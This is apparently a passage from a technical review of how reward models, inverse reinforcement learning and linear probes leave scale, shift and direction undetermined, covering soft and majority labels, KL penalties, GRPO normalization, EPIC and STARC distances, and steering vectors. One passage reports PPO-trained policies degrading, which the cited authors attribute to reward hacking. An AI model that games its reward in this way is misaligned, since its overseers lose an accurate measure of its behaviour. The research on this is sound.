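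Real votes show some of this inconsistency. Xing used 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers, to test whether any single score per model could produce the observed win rates. The test rejected this (p = 0.008), but the best such scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. The test also pools votes over many people and prompts, which can create the same pattern without any difference in attention. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to p = 0.06.

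### Majority votes stretch the scale, and split votes shrink it

The unit comes from noise in the labels, so removing the noise leaves the unit undetermined. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with logistic noise determine the sizes of reward differences, while noiseless comparisons determine only the order of the rewards. Developers often reduce the noise in their data by collecting several votes per comparison and keeping only the majority answer.

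Let d be the reward gap between the winner and the loser. The loss on a single hard verdict is −log σ(d), which is 0.313 at d = 1, 0.0067 at d = 5 and 0.000045 at d = 10, and it keeps falling as d grows. If some scoring function puts every labeled pair in the right order, the data are separable, and multiplying its scores by a larger number always lowers the loss, so no finite multiplier minimizes it. The weights of a logistic probe grow for the same reason when a linear boundary separates its labels. In practice, the end of training or the smoothness of the network stops the growth. The unit of reward then depends on the number of training steps and the learning rate as well as on the annotators.

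Soft labels record the share q of annotators who chose A. The loss becomes −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d), where d is now A's reward minus B's. Its slope is σ(d) − q, so the minimum is at d = log(q / (1 − q)). Here are the gaps that minimize the loss on a pair with five votes.

| Votes for A and B | Best gap with soft labels | Best gap with majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | no limit | no limit |
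| 4 and 1 | 1.39 | no limit |
| 3 and 2 | 0.41 | no limit |

Majority labels change the unit even if annotators vote on many similar pairs and the fit stays finite. With the hurried annotators above, a majority of five picks the better response 72% of the time instead of 62%, which raises the reward gap from 0.5 to 0.95. With the careful annotators, the rate rises from 95% to 99.9% and the gap from 3 to 6.9. Voting multiplies the small gap by 1.9 and the large one by 2.3, so no single factor converts the scores back to the original unit.

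Fang and colleagues trained reward models on majority and soft labels and confirmed that soft labels gave smaller gaps. Neither kind of label was more accurate on both benchmarks. Models trained on about 8,000 comparisons from MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per pair, ranked 75.9% of pairs correctly on one benchmark with majority labels and 71.7% with soft labels. On the other, the figures were 57.1% and 59.3%. The predicted probabilities on the second benchmark were much worse with majority labels, with a Brier score (the average squared error of the probability) of 0.295, against 0.236 for soft labels. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the majority-label model's score.

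Soft labels have a drawback too, because they can hide disagreement among annotators. Suppose half the annotators love one poem and hate another, and the other half feel the reverse. The votes split evenly, so the reward gap is zero, just as it would be for two nearly identical poems. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each response a single number and has no separate parameter for disagreement.

### A penalty against large rewards

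If the loss keeps falling as score gaps grow, one remedy is to penalize large gaps directly. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, first looked for the part of the network that makes the gaps grow. The score comes from a linear layer on the final hidden state, so a gap can grow through a longer weight vector, a larger difference between the hidden states or closer alignment between that difference and the weights. The length of the weight vector stayed close to its starting value of 1 throughout training, while the difference between the hidden states kept growing and became more uneven. Hong and colleagues argue that this makes reward models fail on unfamiliar responses.

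Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), adds to the loss

w · (average reward over all responses in the batch)²,

where w is a small weight. Despite their description of it as a limit on extreme rewards, the formula mainly acts on the zero. A batch with scores of 1 and −1 has an average of 0, and so does a batch with scores of 10 and −10. Neither incurs any penalty. The paper gives a gradient proportional to each response's own reward, which would indeed shrink large scores, but differentiating the formula gives a gradient proportional to the batch average. Hidden-state lengths did become much less spread out with BSR, perhaps because a large reward shared by every response needs a large shared component in the hidden states. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this.

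Hong and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true judge. They trained new models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 pairs labeled by ArmoRM, with responses from 17 language models. They tested the new models on familiar prompts and response sources, on new prompts, on responses from four new language models, and on new prompts and new sources together. BSR agreed best with ArmoRM in all four tests. With plain Bradley–Terry training, rank correlation with ArmoRM was 0.705 on new prompts with familiar sources but fell to 0.587 when the sources were also new.

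Three other losses help explain the result. One adds extra pressure to push winners' scores up and losers' down, and was consistently less accurate than Bradley–Terry. A hinge loss, which stops pushing once the gap reaches a set size, sometimes beat Bradley–Terry on new sources. Both results fit the idea that oversized gaps do harm. The last loss divides the gap by √(r(A)² + r(B)²) and did worst of the obvious fixes, falling short in every test. That ratio can't exceed √2, so the loss can't predict a preference stronger than about 80%. The loss also leaves the unit completely undetermined, because multiplying both scores by a positive c doesn't change the ratio.

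Hong and colleagues also trained a language model with each kind of reward model. The true judge's score stopped rising in the second half of the run under plain Bradley–Terry but kept rising with BSR.

The results on real data were more mixed. On RM-Bench, which tests reward models on pairs of graded difficulty, BSR raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% at the largest w. Accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an AI judge, a language model trained with a BSR reward model at a smaller w had a length-corrected win rate of 9.0%, against 8.4% with the plain reward model, and its answers were about 40% shorter. The plain reward model in these tests was another team's published model, so differences in training other than BSR could explain part of the gap.

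### A model that learns the noise as well

The Gaussian reward model does have a place to record disagreement: a divisive poem can have a large standard deviation s without its mean r moving towards its rival's. The cost is the fixed unit, as the following proof shows. Multiply every r and every s by the same positive number c. Then

P(A beats B) = Φ( (c·r(A) − c·r(B)) / √(c²·s(A)² + c²·s(B)²) )

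= Φ( c·(r(A) − r(B)) / (c·√(s(A)² + s(B)²)) )

= Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ).

Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive c leaves the probability of each comparison unchanged, because c factors out of the square root and cancels. The loss is therefore the same on any dataset. For example, if A has a mean of 2 and B a mean of 1, both with a standard deviation of 1, annotators should prefer A 76% of the time. The same holds if the means are 20 and 10 and both standard deviations are 10.

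Fang and colleagues state this for one constant c. But annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, so A and B share the same x, and the proof works just as well with a different c(x) for each prompt. Adding the free shift gives the whole family:

r becomes c(x)·r + b(x), and s becomes c(x)·s, with c(x) above zero.

A developer who sends the responses with the largest s to human reviewers is therefore sorting prompts partly by an arbitrary c(x). Choosing among responses to one prompt is safer, because a cautious rule that ranks them by r − k·s, with k positive, gives the same order for every c(x) and b(x), since c(x) multiplies the whole expression. Fang and colleagues found that such rules picked better responses than ranking by the mean alone.

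With few responses per prompt, even more is undetermined. Three responses have three means and three standard deviations, which leaves four quantities after removing the free c(x) and b(x), but there are only three pairs to compare. Only what the network has learned from other prompts can supply the missing constraint.

Statisticians have long fixed the free unit by convention. Thurstone's original model divides each difference in merit by a common σ, and *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) sets σ to 1. This works if the noise is the same for every item. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) allows the noise in two responses' values to be correlated. It proves that pairwise choices can't recover the means and the correlations, but that choices of the best of three can, once conventions fix the zero and the unit. The unit still needs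 a convention because multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't change which response is best.

Fang and colleagues found that the Gaussian model performed about as well as Bradley–Terry, and that its r and s remained strongly correlated instead of separating quality from disagreement. Their two anchor thresholds, which set the undetermined reward unit externally, weakened this correlation.

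### The unit sets the strength of the KL penalty

Like the length penalty discussed earlier, the KL penalty makes the unit of the reward matter, because training trades the reward off against the penalty. The optimal policy depends on the reward only through e^(r/λ), so multiplying r by c has the same effect as dividing λ by c.

For the same two groups of annotators, the table shows how often the optimal policy gives the better of two responses when the true gap between them is 1 and the reference model produces them equally often.

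| λ | Reward gap 3 (careful annotators) | Reward gap 0.5 (hurried annotators) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 73% |
| 1/6 | above 99.9% | 95% |

At λ = 1, the policy gives the better response exactly as often as the annotators chose it. The policy for the careful annotators is further from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 0.50, compared with 0.03 for the hurried annotators' policy. The hurried annotators' policy moves equally far only when λ is reduced to 1/6.

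A value of λ that worked for one reward model is therefore a poor guide to the right value for the next. Better labels, more training epochs or a switch to majority votes can all enlarge the rewards, which weakens the penalty even if λ stays the same. If the rewards grow by the same factor on every prompt, trying several values of λ will correct for it. But no single λ can correct for noise that varies by prompt. If annotators are reliable about jokes and unreliable about medical advice, training changes the model's jokes a lot and its medical answers only a little, even if the medical answers vary widely in quality.

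A result from Fang and colleagues fits the view that scale matters for training but not for ranking. Their soft-label, majority-label and plain Gaussian reward models performed similarly at picking the best of several responses. Under PPO, which uses the sizes of the rewards, the policies trained with the majority-label and Gaussian models soon got worse, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. They didn't rescale the rewards to isolate the effect of the unit, so other errors in those models might be responsible.

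### Dividing the unit out

GRPO subtracts each group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes both the shift and the unknown unit. In a group of two responses, the rewards become +1 and −1 whether they differ by 3, as with the careful annotators, or by 0.5, as with the hurried ones.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SetGRPO*, tested this invariance in a real training setup. Their method adds a filter to GRPO that skips groups for which random variation in the grader might reverse the direction of the update. They froze the responses and the policy, replaced each reward r with a·r + b, and measured the cosine similarity between the old and new training coefficients and between the old and new updates. A cosine similarity of 1 means the direction did not change.

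| Change to the rewards | Similarity of coefficients | Similarity of updates | Filter decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5r − 1 | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0% |
| r (no change) | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0% |
| 2r + 1 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0% |
| 3r − 2 | 0.9997 | 0.9995 | 0% |

The tiny departures from 1 are numerical error. The test checks an algebraic identity, so it mainly shows that the code implements the formula correctly.

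Normalization also removes the difference between prompts with large and small reward gaps. Rewards of 2 and 0 become +1 and −1, and so do rewards of 0.02 and 0. This discards a real difference if the first prompt has one much better answer, but it corrects for annotator noise if the second prompt was merely harder to judge. Xing's result means that comparisons alone can't show which explanation is right.

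A small gap between rewards may be only error in the reward model. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as a true value plus noise. If the responses in a group are about equally good, most of the spread is noise, and dividing by the standard deviation scales it up to the size of a real difference. Leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of the trained model's answers with a Bradley–Terry reward, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

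Dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation distorts them less when they only mark answers right or wrong, because their spread can't become arbitrarily small. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.33 with one right answer and 0.5 with four. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that the division therefore changes the relative weight of groups by a factor of at most 1.51. The paper also considers a recommender whose reward for an item is the share of people who named it. If one list in a group of eight hits an item that one person out of 40 named, and the other lists hit nothing, the rewards are 0.025 and seven zeros, and normalization gives the hit an advantage of 2.6. A hit on an item that all 40 people named gets the same advantage, so one person's vote counts 40 times as much as it should.

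In one run with this averaged reward, the policy's KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Adding a control on output length let a similar run on a different model train normally, so the amplified votes alone were not enough to cause the collapse.

Later variants of GRPO treat the standard deviation differently, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. For right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO skips dividing by the standard deviation, so its update is proportional to its square, which gives even less weight to groups that are nearly all right or all wrong. With a learned reward, skipping the division also makes the update depend on the reward's unknown unit again.

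Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch is a compromise that cancels a factor c common to all prompts and keeps the ratio between one prompt's gaps and another's. In the recommender experiments, the averaged reward kept improving with a batch-wide scale, but dividing within each group still helped on a 2-billion-parameter model.

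## Rewards over many steps: the wider set of equivalent reward functions

A task with many steps has more equivalent reward functions than a task with one step, because reward can move between steps without changing which behavior is best. Researchers model such tasks as Markov decision processes. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends on the environment, and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The return is the sum of these rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy maximizes the expected return.

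### Potential shaping

Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Potential shaping replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains (discounted) potential when it enters a state and pays it back when it leaves. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, shaping adds this to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

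The sum telescopes, so the potentials of s₁ and s₂ cancel. If the task ends at s₃, Φ(s₃) is 0 by definition and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so this amount is the same for every policy.

For example, suppose an agent can take two routes from Start to End, with γ = 0.9. The potentials are 4 for Start, 10 for A, 20 for B, 0 for C, 10 for D and 0 for End.

| Route | Rewards | Return | Shaped rewards | Shaped return |
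|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, A, B, End | 0, 0, 10 | 8.10 | 5, 8, −10 | 4.10 |
| Start, C, D, End | 2, 2, 2 | 5.42 | −2, 11, −8 | 1.42 |

Both returns fall by 4, the potential of Start, so the first route is still better by 2.68. The rewards for single steps look very different. For example, the reward for the step from B to End changes from +10 to −10.

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. If a task never ends, the leftover term γ^T·Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as the number of steps T grows. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that optimal policies therefore stay the same for any transition probabilities. Any other added term changes the optimal policies for some reward and some environment.

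Adding a constant to every reward can change which route is best when routes differ in length. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 1 per step adds 2.71 to the return of a three-step route but only 1 to that of a one-step route, so it favors longer routes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travelers' preferences from their routes, therefore treats constant shifts as harmless only if episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled.

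### Redistribution over next states

Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and the true reward is 2 in both cases. A reward of 10 for X and −6 for Y has the same average, so every policy has the same expected return. Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution for any change to the reward that preserves its average over next states for each action in each state. This includes any change to the reward for transitions that can't happen. No such change is possible if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

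### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions fit each of several data sources equally well, given unlimited data. Some sources record behavior, such as that of a Boltzmann-rational agent, which takes action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(β·A(s, a)). Here β is the rationality coefficient, and the advantage A(s, a) is the difference in return between taking action a and taking the best action. Other sources are comparisons of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.

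| Data | Changes to the reward that fit equally well | Scale fixed? | Enough to find an optimal policy? | Enough to rank all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal behavior | any that keep the same optimal actions | no | yes | rarely |
| Boltzmann-rational behavior, β known | shaping, redistribution | yes | yes | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, β known | shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; unreachable transitions | yes | yes | yes |
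| Noisy comparisons of any fragments, β known | impossible transitions only | yes | yes | yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | scale and impossible transitions; in some environments, more | no | not always | not always |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | as for noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, plus scale | no | yes | yes |

The last two columns assume that the agent will act in the environment where the data came from.

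All three sources fix the scale by assuming that mistakes become rarer as the difference in return grows, at a known rate β. The same kind of noise in annotators' choices set the unit for single responses. Noise that doesn't depend on the difference in return would not help. For example, an agent that takes an optimal action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise reveals no more about the reward than a perfectly optimal agent. If β is unknown, the scale is again undetermined, as it is for single responses.

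Comparisons of trajectory fragments also determine the reward function's zero point, because they include comparisons of a single step with an empty trajectory, whose return is 0. Annotators would have to judge whether the step is better than the empty trajectory, and preference datasets seldom include such judgments.

Even noiseless comparisons of outcomes can be too weak to identify an optimal policy. Suppose an agent acts once, choosing between a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 3 or 0. The gamble is better, with an average of 1.5. If the reward of 3 were 1.5 instead, the three outcomes would keep their order, but the gamble's average would fall to 0.75 and the sure reward would be better. A person would rank the outcomes the same way in both cases but choose differently between the gamble and the sure reward. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that choices between lotteries determine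 the return up to an affine transformation. Researchers also use such choices to test whether language models have consistent preferences.

### Distances that ignore the ambiguity

Evaluating a reward-learning method requires measuring how far the learned reward is from the true one. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because multiplying a reward by 100 produces a large difference but the same ranking of policies, while 0.01·R and −0.01·R differ very little but rank policies in opposite orders.

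Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first puts each reward into a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn at random. If Φ(s) rises by 1, the first term falls by 1 and the term −R(s, A, S′) rises by 1, so the change cancels. The canonical form is a kind of gauge fixing. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions. Correlation ignores scale and shift. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

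Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the true return lost by optimizing the learned reward instead of the true one. The limit is

16K · ‖R‖ · EPIC distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K measures how well the chosen transitions cover those that the optimal policies make. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, the multiplier could reach about 1.3 million, so the bound says little unless the distance is tiny.

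S and S′ are drawn independently, so the canonical form uses rewards for transitions that may never occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward can be wildly inaccurate on these transitions because it was never trained on them. Its alternative, DARD, uses the environment's own transitions. Gleave and colleagues included impossible transitions on purpose, because some may become possible when the agent is deployed in a different environment.

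Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also ignore redistribution. A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. It replaces each reward with a canonical form. One choice is the average, over the next states S′ that the action can lead to, of R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy.
2. It divides the result by its overall size, which removes the scale.
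3. It measures the distance between the two results.

If the fixed policy in the route example takes each route half the time, the original and shaped rewards have the same canonical form, which is 1.34 for going to A, −1.34 for going to C and 0 for every other step. The other steps get 0 because the only real choice is between A and C. Dividing the canonical form by its size gives 0.71 and −0.71, and the result would be the same if every reward were doubled.

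A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the distance between the true and learned rewards is d, replacing a policy with one whose learned return is at least as high lowers the true return by at most U · d times the gap between the best and worst true returns, where U is a constant for the environment. Some such replacement lowers it by at least L · d times the same gap, where L is a positive constant. The worst-case loss is therefore small exactly when d is small.

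EPIC has no such guarantee, because its bound grows with the size of the rewards, and shaping can make rewards very large while returns barely vary. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can give a lower bound on regret for every environment at once, because regret is always zero in an environment where actions have no effect. STARC avoids this problem by measuring distance for one environment at a time.

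Skalse, Motwani and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance of matching design. In a simulated robot-arm task too large for exact calculation, the estimated STARC distances ranked four altered rewards correctly. But the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9, when the correct value is 0. In large environments, the estimates are therefore more useful for comparing rewards than for certifying that one of them is safe.

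### When the environment changes

Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. Gleave and colleagues use this example to show that an agent optimizing the learned reward behaves perfectly while A is available, but goes to C, the worst state, when it isn't. Optimal behavior in an environment with A doesn't reveal the error.

Redistribution causes a worse problem, because it preserves averages only under the old probabilities. Rewards of 1,002 for X and −998 for Y average 2 when X and Y are equally likely. If X becomes 51% likely, the average is 22. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some pairs of rewards that fit the original data equally well are at the maximum STARC distance, 1, from each other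 in the new environment. At least one reward in each such pair is at least 0.5 from the true reward.

The same holds for a change in the discount factor. With γ = 0.5 in the route example, the original rewards give returns of 2.5 and 3.5, so the second route is better. The shaped rewards give 6.5 and 1.5, which makes the first route better, because the shaping terms cancel only for γ = 0.9.

These results describe the worst case among all rewards. Positive results exist if rewards depend only on the state and action and stay within fixed bounds. Under these conditions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward learned from a noisily rational expert in one environment transfers approximately to similar environments. Demonstrations from two environments can be enough for transfer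 to any environment, but only if the two differ substantially. In one of their examples, an expert earns reward for being in one of two states. The expert's actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second, so a reward with the opposite sign fits both sets of behavior nearly perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do control the state, that reward leads the agent away from the state the expert was rewarded for.

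Choosing environments well reduces the number of demonstrations needed. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) first collects demonstrations in each available environment, then returns to whichever would add the most information about the uncertain parts of the reward. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which isn't true of a neural reward model.

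### When the model of behavior is wrong

All of these results assume that people behave as the model says. Skalse and Abate ask how wrong the model can be before the learned reward ranks policies incorrectly. The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong β, which changes the reward's scale. It does not tolerate a wrong discount factor, and people appear to discount the future differently from the standard formula. If the learned reward only has to give the right optimal policy, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates any agent that takes every action sometimes and optimal actions most often. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behavior tolerates no error.

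A small error in the observed behavior can lead to a large error in the learned reward. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behavior guarantees a small STARC error in the reward whenever the error in the policy is small. For example, an agent with β = 1 and a reward gap of 0.01 between two actions takes the better action 50.25% of the time, and would take the same action 49.75% of the time if the gap were reversed. Even with 40,000 observed choices, the standard error is 0.25 percentage points, so the sign of the gap remains uncertain. This uncertainty matters because a small learned gap can result from hurried annotators as well as from low stakes.

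### One prompt, one response

A reward model that scores a single response is a Markov decision process with one step. The prompt x is the starting state, the whole response y is the action, and the episode then ends in a state with potential 0. Shaping adds γ·0 − Φ(x) = −Φ(x) to the reward, so the discount factor drops out and the added term is the free shift b(x). The shift of 5 in the earlier two-prompt example is a potential of −5 at the second prompt. Redistribution cannot change the reward, because every response leads to the same end state. Only b(x) remains, along with the scale if the size of the annotators' noise is unknown. Scoring each turn of a conversation separately would bring back the potentials of the states in between.

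The STARC canonical form also simplifies to r(x, y) minus the average reward of a fixed policy's responses to x, which is the reference centering that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested. Centering can change how two policies compare only if they answer different prompts. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves more generally that if two sets of behavior begin from different mixes of starting states, some choice of potentials reverses their order.

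## Linear probes: direction, sign, length and threshold

Labels on single items can determine quantities that comparisons leave open. A logistic probe turns an item's activations h into a score z = w·h + b and applies σ to that score alone, so adding a constant to z changes the loss. Training therefore fixes the score's zero point and usually its scale. Both still depend on factors unrelated to what the network represents, such as the mix of training examples, the penalty on large weights and the units of the activations.

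### The parts of the score

Let u be the unit vector in the direction of w, so that z = |w|·(u·h) + b. The direction u sets the relative weight of each activation and alone determines how the probe ranks items, so reversing its sign reverses the ranking. The length |w| is the change in score per unit of activation along u. For a given |w|, the intercept b sets the threshold, because z crosses zero where u·h = −b/|w|.

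Doubling both w and b doesn't move the point where the probability crosses 50%. The ranking and the accuracy stay the same, but a probability of 73% becomes 88%. Researchers usually judge probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive item outscores a random negative one. AUROC depends only on the probe's direction, u, so a probe can have a nearly perfect AUROC and badly wrong probabilities.

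Labels determine the sign of a probe's direction because they record which items are true. Contrast-consistent search trains on statements and their negations without labels, so it leaves the sign undetermined.

The intercept depends on how common each class is in the training data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from language models that reason in writing before they answer. They copied each state into a second run in which the model had to answer at once, and labeled the state by whether that answer was correct. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, 17% of the states led to a correct answer. The probes were trained on balanced classes, so a score of 0 from a well-fitted probe means a 50% chance of a correct answer in the training set. Among all the states, by Bayes' rule, the same score means a chance of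 about 17%. Lowering b by 1.59 would correct this without changing w or the probes' average AUROC of 0.84.

### Where the length comes from

Researchers commonly compute w in one of three ways. The difference of means subtracts the average activation of the false items from that of the true items. Ridge regression fits the labels by least squares, with a penalty κ|w|² that grows with the length of w. Logistic regression minimizes the logistic loss, usually with the same kind of penalty.

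Suppose h is a single number, with a mean of 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and a standard deviation of 2 within each class. Half the statements are true. The weights below are fitted without a penalty, before and after multiplying every activation by 10.

| | Difference of means | Least squares, labels +1 and −1 | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Score of an item with activation 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
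| Weight after multiplying activations by 10 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Score of the same item, activation now 10 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

All three probes rank items identically, but only the logistic score is in log-odds, so a score of 0.5 means a probability of about 62%. When the activations are scaled up, the difference of means grows because it is a displacement in activation space, while the fitted weights shrink because they convert activations into a score.

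With a penalty, rescaling the activations no longer rescales the fitted weights by exactly the inverse factor. In the example, the least-squares weight with penalty κ is 1/(5 + κ), where 5 is the total variance of h. Setting κ = 5 halves the weight, from 0.2 to 0.1. If the activations are multiplied by 10, the variance becomes 500 and the same penalty shrinks the weight by only 1%.

The penalty matters more in real networks, because h has thousands of entries and researchers often have fewer training examples than that. Some w then nearly always separates the labels perfectly, and without a penalty its length would keep growing, as score gaps do with separable comparisons. The penalty stops this growth and so sets the unit. It also affects the direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that as the penalty vanishes, a logistic probe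 on separable data tends toward the maximum-margin direction, the one that leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest examples.

With fewer training examples than entries in w, the training data also leave part of w undetermined, because adding any vector orthogonal to all the training activations changes none of the training scores. The penalty selects the w that has no such component, which is gauge fixing. This is a sensible convention, but new activations may well vary along those directions, and the training data don't determine how the score should respond.

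### Activations have units too

Many researchers standardize activations before fitting a probe, subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A weight of 1 on a standardized entry is equivalent to a weight of 1/s on the raw entry, where s is the standard deviation. For example, if two entries have standard deviations of 0.1 and 10 and both have a standardized weight of 1, their raw weights are 10 and 0.1, so in raw activations the probe points almost entirely along the first entry. Adding the standardized weights to raw activations would shift them in a direction about 44 degrees away from the probe's direction.

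Raw scores from two models are not comparable for the same reason. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report an average toxicity score of 102.52 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.43 in Llama-3.2-1B. When they removed the internal features that fed only the probe, the scores fell by 61.24 and 0.53, and they attribute the difference in size to scale. The percentage falls, 60% and 123%, are not comparable either, because these scores have no true zero. Dividing each fall by the standard deviation of that probe's scores over the same texts would cancel the unit.

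The same problem arises when comparing probe scores across layers of a single model. Palit and colleagues locate a concept at the layer where the average score of its positive examples rises most. A layer with longer activation vectors can produce such a rise even if it separates the classes no better than the previous layer.

Activation scale can differ greatly between models. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, activation vectors had a length of about 10 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. The average variance of one entry within a class was about 0.01 in LLaMA and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. A penalty of κ = 1 would far exceed the variance in LLaMA and make almost no difference in Gemma, so Sadeghi and Becker express penalties as multiples of the variance.

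To carry a direction from one model to another, they fit linear maps between the two models' activations on neutral text. A steering vector is multiplied by the map from the source model to the target, so it transforms like the difference of means in the table. A probe is multiplied by the transpose of the map from the target back to the source, so it transforms like the fitted weights. Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The map's constant term shifts every score by the same amount, which leaves AUROC unchanged, but a threshold chosen in one model has to be corrected for the shift before it is used in the other.

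### A good detector can be a poor lever

Suppose one activation entry contains a truth signal plus noise, and a second entry contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so w = (1, −1). The class averages differ only in the first entry, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). The probe puts weight on the second entry only to cancel the noise, so adding w to the activations would needlessly change that entry.

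*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle instructions of different priority, found directions by difference of means, by a difference of means adjusted for variance, and by logistic regression. All three separated the classes, but the average cosine similarities between pairs of directions were only 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

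Sadeghi and Becker tested whether such differences matter for steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change the model's behavior. They built a range of directions from a noise-cancelling probe to the difference of means and compared them at equal side effects, measured by how much steering changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The best steering directions lay closer to the difference of means. A layer sweep gave the same result in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

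For truthfulness, the best probing direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two were about equal, and an intermediate direction was 27% to 56% better than the difference of means. When the texts for probing and steering matched, that gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

### Steering strength

Steering replaces h with h + α·v, where v is the steering vector and α the strength. For any number c other than zero,

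h + α·v = h + (α/c)·(c·v),

so v with strength α and c·v with strength α/c are the same intervention. Only the product α·v matters. The difference of means in the table has a length of 2, so using it at strength 3 is the same as using a vector of length 1 at strength 6. Reporting a strength without the length of the vector is like reporting a price without the currency.

Steering also changes the probe's score by α·(w·v). The intercept b cancels in this difference, so steering cannot show whether b is correct.

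A common remedy is to express the push as a fraction of the activations' length. This removes the effect of v's arbitrary length but doesn't make models equally sensitive. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, a 1% push in Gemma had a side effect similar to that of a 10% push in the other two models.

Mehrafarin and Konstas avoid the question of length by rotating a hidden state towards a target without changing the state's length. A single rotation raised LLaMA's average accuracy at answering without written reasoning from 46% to 85% over 25 tasks. Each question needed its own target, built using the correct answer, and sharing one target across a whole task did not improve accuracy.

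### Directions that the later layers ignore

The ambiguity in steering vectors goes well beyond scale. Suppose the activations have two entries and the later layers use only their sum. Adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (−2, 3) raises the sum by 1, so all three vectors have exactly the same effect on the output. Yet (1, 0) and (−2, 3) point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.55, and the second is 3.6 times as long.

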